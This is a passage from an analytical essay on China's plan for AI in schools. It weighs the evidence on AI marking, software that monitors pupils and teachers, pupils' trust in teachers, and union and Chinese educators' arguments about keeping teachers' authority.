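*When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026) found that teaching assistants on a university course in mathematical proof often disagreed with an AI's grades but liked its comments on work with major errors. This evidence is only a rough guide to how AI would mark a Chinese ten-year-old's composition.

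Human marking is also more reliable for some tasks than others. England's exam regulator, Ofqual, reported in 2018 that in maths, candidates had about a 96% chance of getting the grade a senior examiner would have given, but in combined English language and literature the chance was only about 52%. It makes sense to compare AI with real teachers who have many essays to mark and little time.

*Understanding Teacher Revisions of Large Language Model-Generated Feedback* (Borchers, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2026) examines 1,349 comments that AI drafted on students' short answers, which 117 teachers could accept, edit or rewrite. They passed on 78% of the comments unchanged, and 57 of the teachers never changed a word. These results cast some doubt on one possible defence of the plan, that teachers will catch the AI's mistakes.

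The teachers were not necessarily careless, since the drafts may have been good and the average teacher handled fewer than 12 of them. They had also decided whether each answer was correct before the AI wrote anything, so they delegated only the explanation. With automatic marking, the AI would judge the answer first, and teachers would probably overrule it less often than they should.

Pupils may do some of the checking. Teachers in *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work* (2025) reported that pupils did not passively accept the AI's feedback and looked to them to confirm, correct or explain it. The University of Hong Kong encourages this in its advice to schools, where it tells teachers to explain how AI helps with marking and to let pupils question its feedback. Teachers then have the final say when pupils question the feedback. That is still authority,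 and perhaps a better kind, but answering each question uses up some of the time the AI saved.

Chinese teachers have less of this authority to lose than teachers in many countries, because university admission depends more on the gaokao than on the marks they give. If AI marks exams like the gaokao, it will replace examiners the pupils never meet.

### Keeping order

Software could help teachers notice problems they might otherwise miss in a class of 45. *教师人工智能应用场景参考框架*, a Chinese framework of AI uses for teachers, includes software that analyses attendance, classroom performance and homework, then produces a warning report on pupils who are often late or do not hand in their work.

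But keeping order also means deciding what to overlook. A teacher who knows that a boy is late because he takes his little sister to school can let it pass. This is harder once the software has reported him, especially if the report also goes to the head teacher.

The plan's analysis of teaching behaviour puts teachers under scrutiny too. At a Chengdu primary school that uses "digital portraits" of its staff, a vice-principal showed a journalist the AI's reports on several teachers. One report said that a teacher called Zhang needed to improve at managing pupils' moral education and should attend a workshop for class teachers, according to 环球网. The advice may be good, but parents who read it in the news with the teacher's surname attached might take Zhang less seriously.

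At the Guangzhou forum, Wang said AI can be useful when it helps teachers reflect on their own work, but opposed using collected data to evaluate them excessively. Lu Xun, a founding member of a youth development centre in Shanghai, wanted teachers to set their own goals and get guidance on reaching them. The plan does not specify who sees the analysis, so it allows the support they both want as well as the excessive evaluation Wang opposes.

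### The adult whom a child trusts

Children trust teachers partly for knowing the answer, but they may also trust one who noticed that they were upset or who was fair when it was inconvenient. The plan's learning companions are for studying, but the ministry's 2025 guide also suggests that pupils confide in an AI assistant about problems such as anxiety over schoolwork. The ministry wants teachers and parents to supervise these conversations, though few teenagers will confide in an assistant while their parents are watching.

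The evidence on whom pupils trust is thin, and neither of the two figures Doucet cites compares AI with teachers. Doucet says a 2024 survey by Hopelab, an American organisation that works on young people's mental health, found that 41% of Americans aged 14 to 22 believed AI would understand their feelings better than a human. Hopelab's published summary gives 41% as the share who expected AI to have both good and bad effects on their lives, so Doucet may have attached the number to the wrong finding. The other figure comes from Common Sense Media, an American group that studies children's media use, which reported in 2025 that a third of teenagers had used AI companions for social interaction and relationships.

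Borchers and colleagues cite a large study in which students rated feedback they knew came from AI as less credible and lower in quality than equivalent feedback from a person. Even students who use a chatbot all day may take a teacher's word more seriously. A school could easily damage that trust by passing off AI comments as the teacher's own.

Children also imitate adults. Lu Yuxiao, the Shenyang teacher who showed her class an AI's mistake, told her pupils to "walk ahead" of AI and not let it lead them. A chatbot can give the same advice, but it can't set the example of an adult taking the trouble to check what AI says.

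In political education, teachers can present the Party's doctrine with conviction or hurry through it, and pupils notice the difference. Software that gives every class the same version would leave teachers less room to do either and give the ministries more control over what pupils hear.

### The case for letting the old authority go

Xiong Zhang, a professor at Beihang University in Beijing, wants teachers to stop being "authoritative figures imparting knowledge" and become guides and companions. Xiong argues in *Teachers to be collaborators in AI-powered classrooms* (2026), published by the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, that AI can write lesson plans, mark assignments and answer basic questions, which leaves teachers free to design what pupils do and work alongside them. Pupils would take more responsibility for their own learning. Xiong and an Estonian commentator share some doubts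 about the traditional role of teachers, but Xiong also warns against treating AI as omnipotent and weakening teachers' guiding role.

Teachers' authority did not always serve pupils well, because some teachers are wrong, unfair or bored, and their pupils used to have nobody else to ask. *Marked Pedagogies* (2026) reviews research in which teachers, especially white teachers, gave students from minorities too much praise and too little useful criticism, partly for fear of seeming racist. Teachers may also assume that boys are better at maths. AI learns from human writing and can pick up the same biases, so using it to mark work would not remove them. But a girl whose teacher expects little of her can now get another opinion, and a shy boy can ask the same question five times without annoying anyone.

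Teachers who explain things well lose little authority when pupils can use AI to check what they are told. Where a teacher's authority depended on pupils being unable to check, its loss is hard to regret.

### The unions' reply

Education International represents more than 33 million education workers and has an obvious interest in keeping teachers important, which is a reason to check Doucet's arguments but not to dismiss them. The report, which is not about China's plan, defends teachers' judgement and their relationships with pupils. It does not defend the idea of the teacher who knows everything.

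Doucet argues that AI makes this judgement more important. Now that a chatbot can write a good essay, an essay no longer shows what the pupil who hands it in understands. Someone has to watch pupils work and talk to them about it, and the teacher is the obvious person. The argument is strong when applied to coursework but weaker where supervised exams decide most outcomes, as they do in China. Even there, teachers need other ways to find out earlier in the year what a pupil has misunderstood.

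The report also raises the question of who is accountable when software gets a judgement wrong. In 2020, when the pandemic stopped England's A-level exams, the regulator used an algorithm that lowered nearly 40% of the grades teachers had proposed. The government gave in within days and restored the teachers' grades, although they were much higher than a normal year's. The algorithm was a statistical formula, very different from a chatbot, but it was just as hard for students to challenge. A pupil who disagrees with a teacher's mark can at least ask for an explanation and appeal to the head.

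Doucet's third worry is about AI's effect on teachers. Research by the Alberta Teachers' Association in Canada found that teachers who use AI do less original planning and spend more time checking and repairing its output. Doucet fears that they will lose the habit of thinking about what a particular class needs, above all in poor schools, where nobody has time to check. This is plausible, but it rests on teachers' own reports. The review by Walker and colleagues includes better evidence from a Turkish trial, separate from the maths trial. This trial gave AI to teachers instead of pupils, and exam scores fell among pupils whose teachers were already less effective.

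Some of the report's claims go further than its evidence. Doucet writes that neuroscience has "confirmed" that relationships are part of the mechanism of learning, citing research that shows people's brain activity can align when they interact. That research does not show that students learn more when they have a warmer relationship with their teacher.

### What "AI assists teachers" leaves open

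Chinese educators usually answer such worries by saying that AI helps teachers and does not replace them. Wu Chunhui, vice-principal of a Beijing high school, told Xinhua that AI is an "auxiliary tool" that cannot replace teachers in guiding values, inspiring thought or showing empathy. Ancsy's Hungarian report, which relays Chinese state media, attributes much the same view to China's education leadership and adds that AI systems cannot yet assess every kind of task reliably. The ministries promise to strengthen the World Digital Education Alliance, whose framework *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Education* (2026), published in Hangzhou, puts "Human Agency" first among its principles.

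Teachers could keep their jobs but lose authority if software did the judging. Scotland's 2026 guidelines, which the government wrote with a teachers' union, are more useful here than an assurance about jobs, because under them AI must not make decisions on behalf of teachers or schools. A teacher could cite that rule in an argument with a head teacher. The Chinese Ministry of Education's plan refers to "human-computer" coordination in teaching but does not give the human the final decision.

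The Chinese speakers in Guangzhou gave more specific reasons for keeping teachers in charge. Wang accepted that AI could take over much of the work of passing on knowledge, but thought it might leave pupils too little room to think and make mistakes. Zeng Biqing, who works at a data science institute at the same university, said that evaluating pupils' progress becomes more important for teachers as AI spreads. That fits Doucet's argument better than a plan for automatic marking. Tian Xuejun, president of the China Education Association for International Exchange, said AI cannot replace the character a person needs to tell right from wrong, or the experience of being with others.

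Senegal's education minister, Moustapha Bamba Guirassy, was the only foreign speaker Xinhua quoted besides Schleicher. He said his country had put training teachers in digital skills and AI ahead of buying equipment. Xinhua did not report any comment from him on China's plan. This priority would suit any government that wants teachers to be able to overrule a machine, because teachers first have to understand what the machine does.

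### Facts, and what schools are for

Researchers could settle much of this. They could have AI and several teachers mark the same compositions independently, then count how often teachers correct the AI's mistakes when they see its marks before giving their own. They could also ask pupils whom they believe in a case like the trapezium, and whether they change their minds after hearing the reasons.

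For now, Port's second claim is right about knowledge, because pupils with a chatbot no longer depend on their teacher for answers. It could become right about marking if schools accept the software's marks as final. There is little sign so far that children have shifted to AI the trust they place in a good teacher. How much control teachers keep over order will depend mostly on who receives the reports.

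Even proof that software marked more fairly than any teacher would not settle whether a child should answer to a person. Doucet thinks a child should, because children learn to live in a democracy partly through "the experience of legitimate authority" and practice in disagreeing. China's national guidelines for teachers, *教师生成式人工智能应用指引*, also support teachers' moral authority and call on them to shape pupils' minds and characters, but instruct them to hold to the mission of educating people for the Party.
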